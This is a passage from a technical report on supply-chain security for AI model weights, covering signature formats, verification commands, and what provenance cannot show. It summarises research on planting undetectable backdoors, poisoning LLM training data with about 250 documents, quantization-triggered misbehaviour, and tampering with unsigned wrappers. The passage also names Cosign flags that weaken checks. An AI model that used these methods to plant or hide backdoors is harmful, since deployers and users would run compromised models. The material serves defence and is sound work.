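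The second command verifies the model by checking the signature and the signer's identity, hashing the files on disk and comparing the hashes with those in the manifest. When Red Hat tried this on Granite 3.2, a small open model from IBM, verification succeeded on the original files and failed after the tester deleted config.json.

The Coalition's paper contradicts itself about missing files. It says that users who need only one of several formats can verify just the files they use, but also that a signature is valid only if every component matches. The tool followed the stricter rule in Red Hat's test, so someone who downloads only part of a repository should expect an error and check which files are missing before treating it as harmless.

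The first stable release, version 1.0, also had a serious bug. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, its command-line tool reported that verification had passed, and exited with a success code, even when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on the exit code would have accepted any model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### A name for the whole model

Other attestations can also use the root digest to refer to the same model. The evaluation predicate from the previous section listed separate digests for the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. If its subject were the root digest, the score of 918 would apply to this exact set of files. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion in the library's code repository, ralphbean follows one model from its producer through a hub to a company's own registry. At each stop, somebody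 adds an attestation about the same root digest, such as an SBOM, a security team's approval or a test result.

These later statements should stay outside the model's signature. In the companion proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that if the manifest included the file that holds them, adding a new scan result would change that file and invalidate the signature. The drawback is that verifying the OMS signature won't detect a deleted attestation, so deployers have to require the attestations they need.

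Two people can compute different root digests for the same model if one hashes in 1 GB pieces and the other hashes whole files, or if only one includes the README. The verification tool reads these settings from the signature, but a person who compares root digests by hand has to know them. File names affect the root digest only through the order of the list. Renaming chat_template.jinja to chat_template_old.jinja would leave the root digest unchanged, but the server might then stop using the template. A full OMS check would catch this because the signed manifest includes the file names.

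### How long hashing takes

Computing the signature takes almost no time, but the tool has to read and hash every byte of the model, both when signing and at each verification. A single processor core with SHA-256 instructions hashes about 2 GB per second. At that rate, the 16 GB of triage weights take 8 seconds, and a model with 700 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 1.4 TB, takes almost 12 minutes.

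An eight-second check adds little to a download that takes several minutes, but a twelve-minute check would delay an operator who needs extra servers quickly during a surge in demand, and would tempt the operator to switch it off.

The library can hash several files at once, which helps with models split into many files. The triage model's weights are in a single file, so the team would have to hash that file in pieces to benefit. With 1 GB pieces, the 1.4 TB model becomes 1,400 separate jobs. Sixteen cores could finish them in about 44 seconds if the storage delivered 32 GB per second, but with a drive that reads 7 GB per second they would take 200 seconds. The manifest would be longer, but 1,400 entries take up only a few hundred kilobytes. The team could also use BLAKE3, a hash function designed to run in parallel, which the library has supported since version 1.1.

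Checking the files on disk also leaves a gap, because someone could change them between the check and loading. The Coalition recommends verifying them right after the download and again just before loading. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead checks the weights after they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). It splits them into 8 KB blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once on the GPU and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It also works on servers that load weights from storage straight into the GPU, without passing them through a program on the main processor.

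Sentry's evaluation covered six models on one workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the CPU, depending on the hash function. In most tests, Sentry's fastest Merkle tree design was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU.

The high figure is for SHA-3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, the OMS default, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and on how Sentry organized the work. The comparison also used the standard method of hashing one block after another, so spreading the work over many processor cores would narrow the gap. A GPU still has a clear advantage for very large models, but the largest model tested was a fifth of the triage model's size.

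A publisher would have to adopt Sentry too before deployers could use it. Its tree gives a different digest from the SHA-256 of a file, so Sentry can't check the weights against an existing OMS manifest. It also hashes only the weights, so the deployer still has to check the tokenizer, chat template and configuration on disk.

### Who signs models today

The tools were ready before most publishers started using them. NVIDIA started first. According to the Coalition's paper, which an NVIDIA employee helped edit, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model of its own published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The model-signing library reached version 1.0 on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF gave the format its name and a formal specification on 25 June.

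By then some signatures in the experimental 0.2 format were already in production. To verify them, version 1.0.1 of the library has to reproduce the old format's bugs exactly. The release notes don't name the publisher of these signatures, though NVIDIA's first signatures date from that time.

IBM signs models in its open-weight Granite family. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions call the feature experimental and warn of breaking changes. The expected identity is an email address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, which IBM's own login service confirms. A deployer can therefore tell that someone with access to that account signed the files, but not which workflow or commit produced them, which a certificate for release.yml would show.

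The large hubs matter most, because they could sign or verify every upload. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which accompanied version 1.0, proposed that Hugging Face and Kaggle check signatures on arrival and show the result on the model's page. HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was working on a prototype for Kaggle, which it owns. Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploads when ralphbean wrote the attestation proposal, and the project still listed it as a goal. Publishers can upload a model.sig file without the hub's help, but few seem to do so. NVIDIA and IBM appear to be the only large publishers that document OMS signatures for their open-weight models, so a deployer who required signatures would have to reject most popular models.

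Download figures suggest the same. DepScope's *model signing*, a page on a site that collects data about software packages, counted 1,584 downloads of the library in one week of spring 2026, fewer than LiteLLM gets in a minute. The count omits the library's ready-made containers and Red Hat's separate version, but these are unlikely to account for the difference.

### Weights as registry artifacts

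A team that already signs its images can avoid a second format by putting the model in the registry. ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), reuses the OCI image format and treats the weights as opaque files (CNCF, 2025). Kubernetes can then mount the model as a volume next to the server's container.

A ModelPack artifact has a manifest with a digest, like any image, so `cosign sign` works on it without changes. The signature covers every file in the artifact, and existing programs that verify image signatures can verify it too.

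| | OMS signature | Registry artifact signed with Cosign |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer signs | A list of the model's files | The digest of the artifact's manifest |
| Where the model can be stored | Anywhere that holds files, including hubs and shared drives | A registry |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the model-signing tool | Anyone with Cosign or a program built on it |
| Checking the unpacked files | Direct, because the list names each file | Indirect, if the layers are archives of several files |

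The last row matters to a company that copies models out of the registry to a shared drive. If each layer is an archive, its signed digest describes the archive, so the unpacked files on the drive can't be checked against it directly. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview tool based on the OMS library, avoids this problem. It signs a model in a registry with an OMS signature, attaches the signature as a referrer and can later compare a local directory with the signed version.

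One reason the Coalition gives for preferring OMS to the registry approach is that signing with Notary (another system for images) and plain in-toto doesn't scale to large models. This argument seems weak, since both sign a short digest, and hashing 16 GB takes the same work whichever format holds the result. Its stronger argument is that most people who train models share them as directories of files, and a signature that works only in a registry would be lost when the model moved to Hugging Face.

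A team can also use both. For registries, ralphbean recommends storing each model file as a layer and attaching the signatures as referrers.

### When the signature covers only some files

An OMS signature covers only the files the signer includes in the manifest. The library's example excludes README.md, which is harmless because the server never reads it. The chat template and configuration affect the model's answers, but a team may be tempted to exclude them to avoid signing again after each edit.

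Deployers can easily miss such an exclusion. Since version 1.1, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the verifier ignores the same files automatically. If the triage team had left out chat_template.jinja, verification would succeed even if an attacker had rewritten the template. The deployer should read the `ignore_paths` field and reject a signature that excludes any file the server loads.

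Version 1.1 also added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that lets verification pass when there are files the manifest doesn't list. By default, such files make it fail. With this option on, an attacker with write access could add a template or script next to the signed files, and some servers would load it. The option is convenient for directories that contain logs or caches, but moving those elsewhere is safer.

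*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) tested which attacks remain possible under partial signing. The researchers changed the answers users saw, without changing the model, by altering two files together. These were the wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and the settings file it reads. They tried 15 language and vision models and made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner.

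| Setting, for the five models in the main test | Share of cases in which the change took effect |
|---|---|
| No defence | 91% to 100% |
| Weights and packages signed, wrapper and settings unsigned | 75% to 82% |

The drop in the second row probably doesn't show that partial signing protects anyone. A signature check that never reads the wrapper can't stop the attack, and the paper attributes the attack's incomplete success to differences in how programs displayed or filtered the output. The paper argues, without measurements, that signing the wrapper and settings too would block the attack "by construction". This reasoning is sound as long as the deployer also checks who signed, because an attacker who uploads a modified copy of a genuine model, as in the paper's scenario, could sign the whole copy under another name.

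Testing the model again might not reveal the change either. On six of the seven test sets, accuracy changed by less than two points because the model's underlying answers remained intact. If someone altered the triage model's wrapper in this way, the model could still score about 918 on a second run of the 1,000 questions.

The OMS manifest covers one directory, but wrapper code often sits elsewhere, in the server's image or in a separate repository. A team that signs both the model's directory and the image, and verifies them before start-up, covers most of what affects the model's output. Settings that an operator enters by hand, such as the system prompt, need their own signature or digest.

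### Malicious code in a signed file

When verification succeeds, the deployer knows that the accepted identity signed this set of files and that the listed files haven't changed since, but not what the files do when a server loads them.

Pickle, a Python format that many models still use, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and loading the file runs them. An attacker who edits those instructions can run any program on the server that loads the model. Google (2025) warns about this in its announcement of model signing, and according to tianpan.co, researchers have found hundreds of malicious models on public hubs, some designed to evade the hubs' scanners. An attacker can sign such a model through Sigstore with an ordinary email account, and the signature will verify. An honest team can also sign a malicious file if someone tampers with it before the signing job runs.

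Deployers therefore need a scanner that looks for code in model files, or a format that can't contain any. Safetensors, the format in the triage example, stores only numbers and a short description of them. The Coalition suggests enforcing the format through a separate rule, so that a server refuses pickle files whoever signed them. The rule should also cover Python scripts in the model's repository, which some loaders run on request.

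Signing reduces how often a model has to be scanned, but does not replace scanning. A company can scan a model once, record the root digest and the result, and then let each server compare digests instead of scanning 16 GB again. When the scanner is updated to recognise a new kind of attack, the company has to scan the model again, because the old result covers only the attacks the scanner could detect at the time.

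When a model fails, a signature is more likely to expose the publisher to liability than to prevent it, since the signature proves who published the model. The Coalition's paper claims the opposite, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

Neither a signature nor a scanner for malicious code can find a backdoor that training has left in the numbers themselves.

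## What provenance cannot show about model weights

A deployer who follows the triage image's provenance to commit 5b1e07 finds the source code of the inference server there. Anyone can search that code for a password stealer, and anyone with the right tools can build it again and compare the result. For the weights, the trail leads to a training script, a base model and a dataset, which tell the deployer much less about the finished model. The case for this rests on four premises:

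1. People can read source code but not weights.
2. Outsiders can often rebuild a program bit for bit, but can rarely repeat a training run that exactly.
3. People change weights after the publisher has signed them, by fine-tuning them further, merging them with other models or compressing them.
4. Knowing everything that went into a model does not tell anyone how it will behave.

There are good objections to all of these. Changed files are the easiest problem to fix, and the gap between inputs and behaviour is the hardest.

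### Looking for a backdoor in the numbers

Most people who install software never read its source code, but one careful reader can find malware and warn everyone else. A public database listed keyv 6.0.0 as malware less than two hours after its release because researchers could read its files and see what they did. The equivalent for weights would be a program that examines 8 billion numbers and reports any backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Researchers have built such detectors for image classifiers. If these detectors worked reliably, it would hardly matter that people can't read weights themselves.

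*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every test the bank can run, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

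One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects the triage image. The altered model changes its answer only if the input hides a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the company's key. Someone who can only query the model cannot detect this backdoor. Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, drawing them from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret pattern. Provenance that named the algorithm, the code and the data would be accurate but would not reveal the backdoor.

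The second construction, though, covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that one version gave its owner no real advantage. Small changes to an input can fool most classifiers even without a backdoor, and an outsider without the key could find more effective changes than the key provided.

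Later work removes some of these limits but adds other conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, but only if honest developers also put their models through obfuscation, a cryptographic scrambling step that is still far too slow for real use. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks, and even a detector with unlimited computing power would miss their backdoor, apart from a small margin of error. The backdoor's owner can make two very different inputs look almost identical to the model, so a suspicious input could pass as a harmless one. Their method requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix and the remaining layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much.

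*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives the result closest to practice, an attack that adds a faint pattern to some weights of a finished image classifier and hides it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is a coin toss. The model's accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a careful buyer might notice. The proof compares the altered model with a noisy copy of the clean one, not with the original file. Anyone who has the original or its signed digest can tell that the weights changed. A signature therefore stops this attack by a middleman, but not by the publisher who signs the model.

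There is less evidence for language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built a language model with triggers that no efficient search can find, even with access to the weights, although an examiner might still notice something odd. So none of these proofs shows that an ordinary model like triage-8b could hide a backdoor from every detector. But the deployer would need a dependable detector, and nobody has one.

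Another possibility is to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work when the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for other, random inputs. The user asks the model only the random ones and combines the results, so an attacker's trigger never reaches the model. Nobody knows of such a structure for sorting messages by urgency. Further training on clean data is a cruder method, and Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some setups but not reliably.

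### Repeating a training run

About 96.9% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, come out identical when independent machines rebuild them, according to a figure cited by Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Training runs almost never do, mainly because of rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

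(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

because the first sum has no room for the extra 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and each model of GPU does this differently. The tiny differences feed into the next step of training, and after many steps the weights have different digests.

This is an engineering problem, and it has a solution. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters whose pretraining anyone can check bit for bit, one step at a time, on an ordinary computer. The researchers, who work at the company Gensyn, removed each source of variation in turn:

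- Every machine adds numbers in the same fixed order.
- Every machine multiplies and adds in two separate steps. Some chips fuse the two and round only once.
- Every machine treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so and the others have to match them.
- Each random number depends only on a seed and a position, however many machines share the work.
- The order of the training text also follows from the seed, so a cluster and a laptop read the same text at the same step.

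This kind of arithmetic is slower. *Verde* (2025), which introduced Gensyn's library for it, measured an overhead of around 60% for a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

Nobody can replay the whole run on one machine, so the researchers want many volunteers to check a few steps each. They write that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" how the model was trained, but that is true only after volunteers have replayed every step. If a dishonest trainer falsified one step in 100,000, volunteers checking steps at random would need to replay 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. However, one honest replay that doesn't match is enough to expose the falsification, and planting a backdoor through the training data probably takes more than one step, which would make it easier to find.

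*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. During training, a program records a small fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data used at every update, and occasionally repeats a step to check it. A verifier can later check whether a particular text was in the training data. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version is a weaker basis for trust than an exact replay because it assumes that the trainer can't take apart or imitate the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines and is protected only by code obfuscation.

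Both methods must account for the random numbers used at the start of training, where the 2022 backdoor is hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that a verifier would have to supply these numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or generate them jointly with several servers, at least one of which is honest. Open-1B derives them from a short seed, so a dishonest trainer can do little more than try different seeds. Liu and Sharma's verifier takes the initial weights as given and can't detect whether someone crafted them.

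The triage team's fine-tuning takes only hours, but it is hard to repeat because the training data are the team's private messages. The premise about training runs is true today more because of secrecy and habit than because of the nature of training.

### Weights that someone changes after signing

Suppose someone quantizes triage-8b to run it on a laptop, compressing its 16-bit weights to between 4 and 5 bits each. This shrinks the model from 16 GB to about 5 GB and usually produces a file in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and ollama. They then upload the new file, but the team's OMS signature covers only the original ones.

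Software has the same problem. Linux distributions compile programs that other people have written and signed, and reproducible builds deal with it by letting anyone repeat the compilation. Liu and Tsai tested whether this also works for quantization. They describe the compressed file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the quantization program and

- W is the full-precision weights
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each block of weights
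- C is the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text
- M is the tokenizer, the chat template and other extras
- E is the environment, meaning the program's version, the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

In August 2026 the researchers examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded the build environment, because the format has no field for it, so the researchers also searched the descriptions on the model pages. Nineteen included the version of llama.cpp, but none included the compiler, the target processor or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. For 148 of the 198, the weights and any calibration file were at least available.

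They then tried to recreate eight published files from four repositories that disclosed more than most:

| What the researchers used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs disclosed on the model page | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe and the arithmetic setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The pages gave the recipe only as a short name such as "Q4_K_M", which did not show that the publisher had chosen a different precision for some parts of the model. A verifier can read the complete recipe in the header of the compressed file. The arithmetic setting controls whether the compiler fuses multiplication and addition into one operation, which is the same cause of variation that Gensyn had to remove. The setting made no difference on x86 processors because the compiler kept the two operations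 separate by default.

On arm64, two files failed to match the originals only because of blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor store as different bytes with the same meaning. The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted to the publisher's machine, and none of the six builds the researchers tried could reproduce it.

So the score of 0 out of 198 reflects missing records, and the files themselves are often repeatable. A verifier could already have recreated at least three of the 198 by guessing the environment. For new files, the fix is to switch off fusing, which made output identical across both tested platforms for all four compression types. In the one model whose quality was measured, this raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The fix was still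 awaiting approval in llama.cpp in September 2026.

The calibration file is harder to reproduce. The researchers recalculated one from the same weights and sample text, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched those in the published file. The differences were tiny, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file and sign its digest.

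### Why signing the compressed file is not enough

The uploader could sign Q. That would show who published the file, but the signature covers only the digest of Q, which doesn't show whether Q was made from W. Someone who inserted a backdoor while compressing the triage model could sign the result just as validly as an honest uploader. An attestation that lists the digest of W as an input doesn't prove the link either, since it is the uploader's own claim. To confirm that Q came from W, someone has to compress W again under the same conditions and get the same bytes.

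A verifier might hope to save time by checking a random sample. Suppose that the file has 1,000 units and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an untouched unit, so the chance of finding at least one altered unit in *k* checks is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

For this to reach 95%, *k* has to be about 300. A verifier who never checks the same unit twice needs 258 checks. If the attacker altered only one unit, the verifier needs 950, which saves little over checking every unit.

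Real files are harder to check because they contain far more units. The researchers estimate that a compressed model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units of 256 weights each, and that finding 100 altered ones would take up to 810,000 checks. Each check also requires the matching piece of the original model. An ordinary digest covers the whole original, so the verifier would have to download all 14 GB to confirm that the piece is genuine, and compressing the whole model again would then be easier.

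Accepting a near match is riskier still. Without a record of the environment, an honestly produced copy can differ slightly from the published file, so a verifier might tolerate small differences. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers could hide about 2 million small random edits within the normal variation between machines. An attacker who chooses the edits needs far fewer. By changing a single row of the model's vocabulary table, the researchers made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The edit failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but a real attacker could change more rows.

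Even an exact match leaves several attacks open:

| What someone did | Does the repeated file match? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the weights during or after compression | No | The honest result has different bytes |
| Chose a harmful calibration file and disclosed it | Yes | The verifier uses the same file |
| Tampered with the conversion that produced W | Yes | Repeating the compression starts from W |
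| Put a backdoor in the original weights | Yes | Compression carries it over |
| Built weights that misbehave only once compressed | Yes | The compression itself is honest |

A verifier can sometimes close the third gap by repeating the conversion too, as the researchers did for the one repository they tried. The last attack is the most troubling, because testing the original model doesn't reveal it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit the rounding of weights in GGUF files to make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Liu and Tsai could not get the published attack code to work in a brief trial on a very small model, so the attack may take some skill. The defence is to test the compressed file, which is the one people run.

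Fine-tuning and merging have had less study. Merging two models mostly means averaging their weights, so it should be easier to repeat than quantization if whoever did it states the input models and their proportions. Fine-tuning is hard to repeat for the same reasons as any other training run.

### Poisoned data with a correct digest

People can't always predict a program's behavior from its source code, and some bugs stay hidden for decades. But a programmer who finds a fault can usually point to the lines that cause it and change them. This is harder with model weights, because a training document's influence is spread through them and the document may look unremarkable.

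Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few documents an attacker needs to poison a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

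Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more of it. The largest model here trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. Its 250 poisoned documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. But when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

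A digest of the dataset reveals only changes made after the developer computed it, so it cannot detect text that an attacker planted on public web pages before the developer collected them. The developer hashes those pages with the rest of the data and signs the result. Every later check then correctly confirms that the model was trained on exactly this data, including the attacker's 250 documents.

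The developer could try to find the poisoned documents first. Sharif's draft standard for AI attestations uses the example of a corpus of 15 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 180,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the same arithmetic as for the compressed files. Software can scan documents faster and would easily spot gibberish.

Inspecting the training data may miss subtler poison. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait. The original form works only if both models come from the same base. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted it into an attack that doesn't depend on which models are involved. The attack worked despite all 11 defences they tried on the data, including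 one in which another model rewrote every sample. Knowing exactly how the attacker had placed the poison did not help filter it out. They recommend examining the trained model as well, which brings back the problem of finding a backdoor in the weights.

Later training might remove the backdoor, but the evidence conflicts. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A further training stage on clean pairs of better and worse answers then disabled it.

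By contrast, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor from the first stage of training survived all the clean stages that followed, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One difference is that poison made up 0.1% of the data in that experiment, several hundred times its share in the 13-billion-parameter model. Writing the poisoned examples another way left a much weaker backdoor. After pretraining, the larger poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean ones 58.3%.

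The triage team therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to clean up a poisoned base model. It also can't rely on its 1,000 questions to expose the poisoning unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

### Training inside trusted hardware

The proposed remedies mostly improve the record of how someone made the model. One of the more complete is the design by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, who work at Intel Labs. They run the training in a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues did with evaluations:

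1. A program inside the training service hashes every dataset, model and script that enters.
2. A verification service compares these digests, and the records that came with the files, with the expected values.
3. The training runs in the TEE, whose hardware measures the software.
4. The program signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the environment, using a key that the TEE generated. This record includes the hashes of the earlier records for each input.
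5. A public log, based on Rekor, stores the record.

A deployer can then follow the hashes from the finished model back to the data without rerunning any step. This would suit the triage team, which could keep its messages private. It also restores some of the advantage of source code, because although the deployer can't read the weights, they can read the training script whose digest the hardware measured and check that it doesn't load anything undeclared. AIBoMGen makes that check unnecessary by allowing only its own training code. If the script also drew its random numbers inside the TEE, a trainer couldn't choose them.

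Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in early tests, which covered the fine-tuning of two modest models, BERT and one that ranks search results. The researchers describe these performance results as preliminary. They explain why attacks should fail but report no attempts to carry any out. These gaps matter more for large models. The prototype relies on a feature of Intel CPUs and does not yet fully cover GPUs, where most training happens. The researchers leave training spread over many machines for future work.

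The deployer also has to trust Intel, the operators of the log and the verification service, and whoever supplied the expected digests. Atlas does not address physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing or power use. It would catch a training service that poisoned the data after the developer hashed it, but documents poisoned before hashing would still get a valid record.

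### Signed links from one model to the next

For compressed models, Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses the model signs a list of all the inputs, including the recipe, the digest of the calibration file and the environment. Independent rebuilders then repeat the compression and publish whether their results match in a public log, so users only have to read the log. The scheme needs only one honest rebuilder, since a single mismatch is enough to reveal a problem, but the compression must produce the same bytes everywhere. The SLSA provenance format can already record these inputs, but no standard that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or a usable description of the environment.

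Sharif's draft covers more, from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each signed record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the data. The second version appeared on 26 August 2026 and expires after six months, in February 2027. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted.

The links between these records are weaker than the word "chain" suggests. The record for the weights contains the hash of the record for the training data, but nothing shows that training used that data and no other. As in TAIBOM, the signer only declares it. The data record also has a field for the result of a search for poisoned documents. In the draft's example the search flagged none, but a developer would report the same result if the search had missed all 250.

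For compressed models, the draft records the largest and the average error in each layer and tells users to reject a file if the errors are too high. This would catch careless tampering but would probably miss Liu and Tsai's edit to a single row, which stays within normal rounding error. The draft also includes a digest of the quantization program, which identifies the program but is not enough to build an equivalent one on another machine. Requiring an exact match would be better wherever the software allows it.

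Every signature in the draft uses P-256, an elliptic curve that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. Sharif promises post-quantum options in a later revision, but a chain meant to support audits years later should have them from the start.

Signed lineage is more useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose the developer of the triage team's base model announces that its training data contained poisoned documents. Anyone could search for the base model's digest, which begins with e41d88, and find triage-8b, because the team listed the base model in its provenance and AI-BOM. They would also find a compressed copy if its maker had signed a record that pointed to the triage weights. The search would miss the copy that somebody made for a laptop and uploaded without a record, and its users might never learn about the poisoned data.

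## Verifying signatures and attestations before deployment

The signed lineage record and the other signatures on the triage image protect a hospital only if its servers check them before running the image. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), producers have to create signatures and consumers or intermediaries have to verify them, at several points along the way. The hospital has to decide which evidence it will accept, then check it at a point where a failure stops the image from running.

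### What Cosign compares

The hospital can check the signature and the evaluation score with two commands:

```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity="$WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" "$IMAGE"

cosign verify-attestation --type example.com/evaluation/v1 \
  --certificate-identity="$WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" "$IMAGE"
```

`$WORKFLOW` stands for release.yml in example/triage at tag v1.0, and `$ISSUER` for GitHub's token service. The order of the checks in the code varies between versions, but logically they run like this:

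1. Cosign looks up the image's digest and downloads the bundles attached to it.
2. It checks that the certificate in a bundle leads back to a Fulcio key in the trusted root file and contains the certificate log's promise.
3. It checks that the Rekor entry is genuine and concerns this signature, this public key and this digest.
4. It checks that the signing time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
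5. It compares the identity and issuer in the certificate with the values that the hospital supplied.
6. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
7. It compares the digest in the signed Statement with the image's digest.

The second command also checks that the predicate type matches the one given after `--type`. If the hospital adds `--policy`, Cosign checks the predicate's contents against rules written in the CUE or Rego language.

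Users can switch some of these checks off. Debian's *cosign verify* manual page for version 2.6.2 lists `--insecure-ignore-tlog`, which skips step 3, and `--insecure-ignore-sct`, which skips the promise in step 2. With `--check-claims=false`, Cosign skips step 7 and prints a warning, according to Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*. Anyone who can write to the registry could then attach the genuine signature for one image to another. People tend to add such options while debugging and forget to remove them, so the hospital should search its scripts for them.

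### Why the verifier must name the signer

Almost anyone with an email address can get a certificate from the public Sigstore service. An attacker could sign a malicious image from an ordinary GitHub account, and every step except the fifth would succeed. Without that step, the hospital learns only that someone signed the image. Cosign therefore refuses to verify a keyless signature unless the user supplies both an identity and an issuer.

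The issuer matters because two login services can vouch for the same email address, and one of them may not check it properly. Sigstore also tells users to decide which Sigstore installation they expect. Anyone can run their own Fulcio and have it issue certificates for any name, so users must get the trusted root file from somewhere other than the server that issued the certificate.

Cosign also accepts a pattern in place of an exact identity, and a careless pattern brings the original problem back. In these examples, `$GITHUB` stands for GitHub's web address:

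| Pattern | Who can satisfy it |
|---|---|
| `.*` | Anyone |
| `^$GITHUB/example` | Any account whose name starts with "example", such as example-labs |
| `^$GITHUB/example/.+` | Any workflow on any branch of any repository in the organisation |
| `^$GITHUB/example/triage/.+` | Any workflow on any branch of the triage repository |
| `^$GITHUB/example/triage/\.github/workflows/release\.yml@refs/tags/v[0-9]+\.[0-9]+$` | release.yml, running on a version tag |

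The third pattern would accept an image from an intern's test repository, though it may appeal to a company that wants one rule for all its images. Sigstore's example, for a Java package, uses the fourth pattern, which anyone who can push a branch to that repository can satisfy. Push access was all the Red Hat attackers needed for their throwaway branches. Chainguard instead gives its users an exact identity, release.yaml on the main branch.

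The pattern needs the `^` and `$` at its ends because Cosign uses Go regular expressions, which otherwise match anywhere in the text. Without them, the pattern `example/triage` would accept a workflow from an attacker's own repository if the attacker named a branch "example/triage". On GitLab, the identity has two slashes between the project and the path of the CI file, and GitLab warns that verification fails with only one. Someone who hits that error may be tempted to loosen the pattern until verification passes.

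A tight pattern still depends on who can create version tags in the triage repository, so the team should restrict that permission. If a shared workflow signs the provenance, the hospital must also use Cosign's `--certificate-github-workflow-repository` option to require example/triage as the source repository.

### Names that change hands

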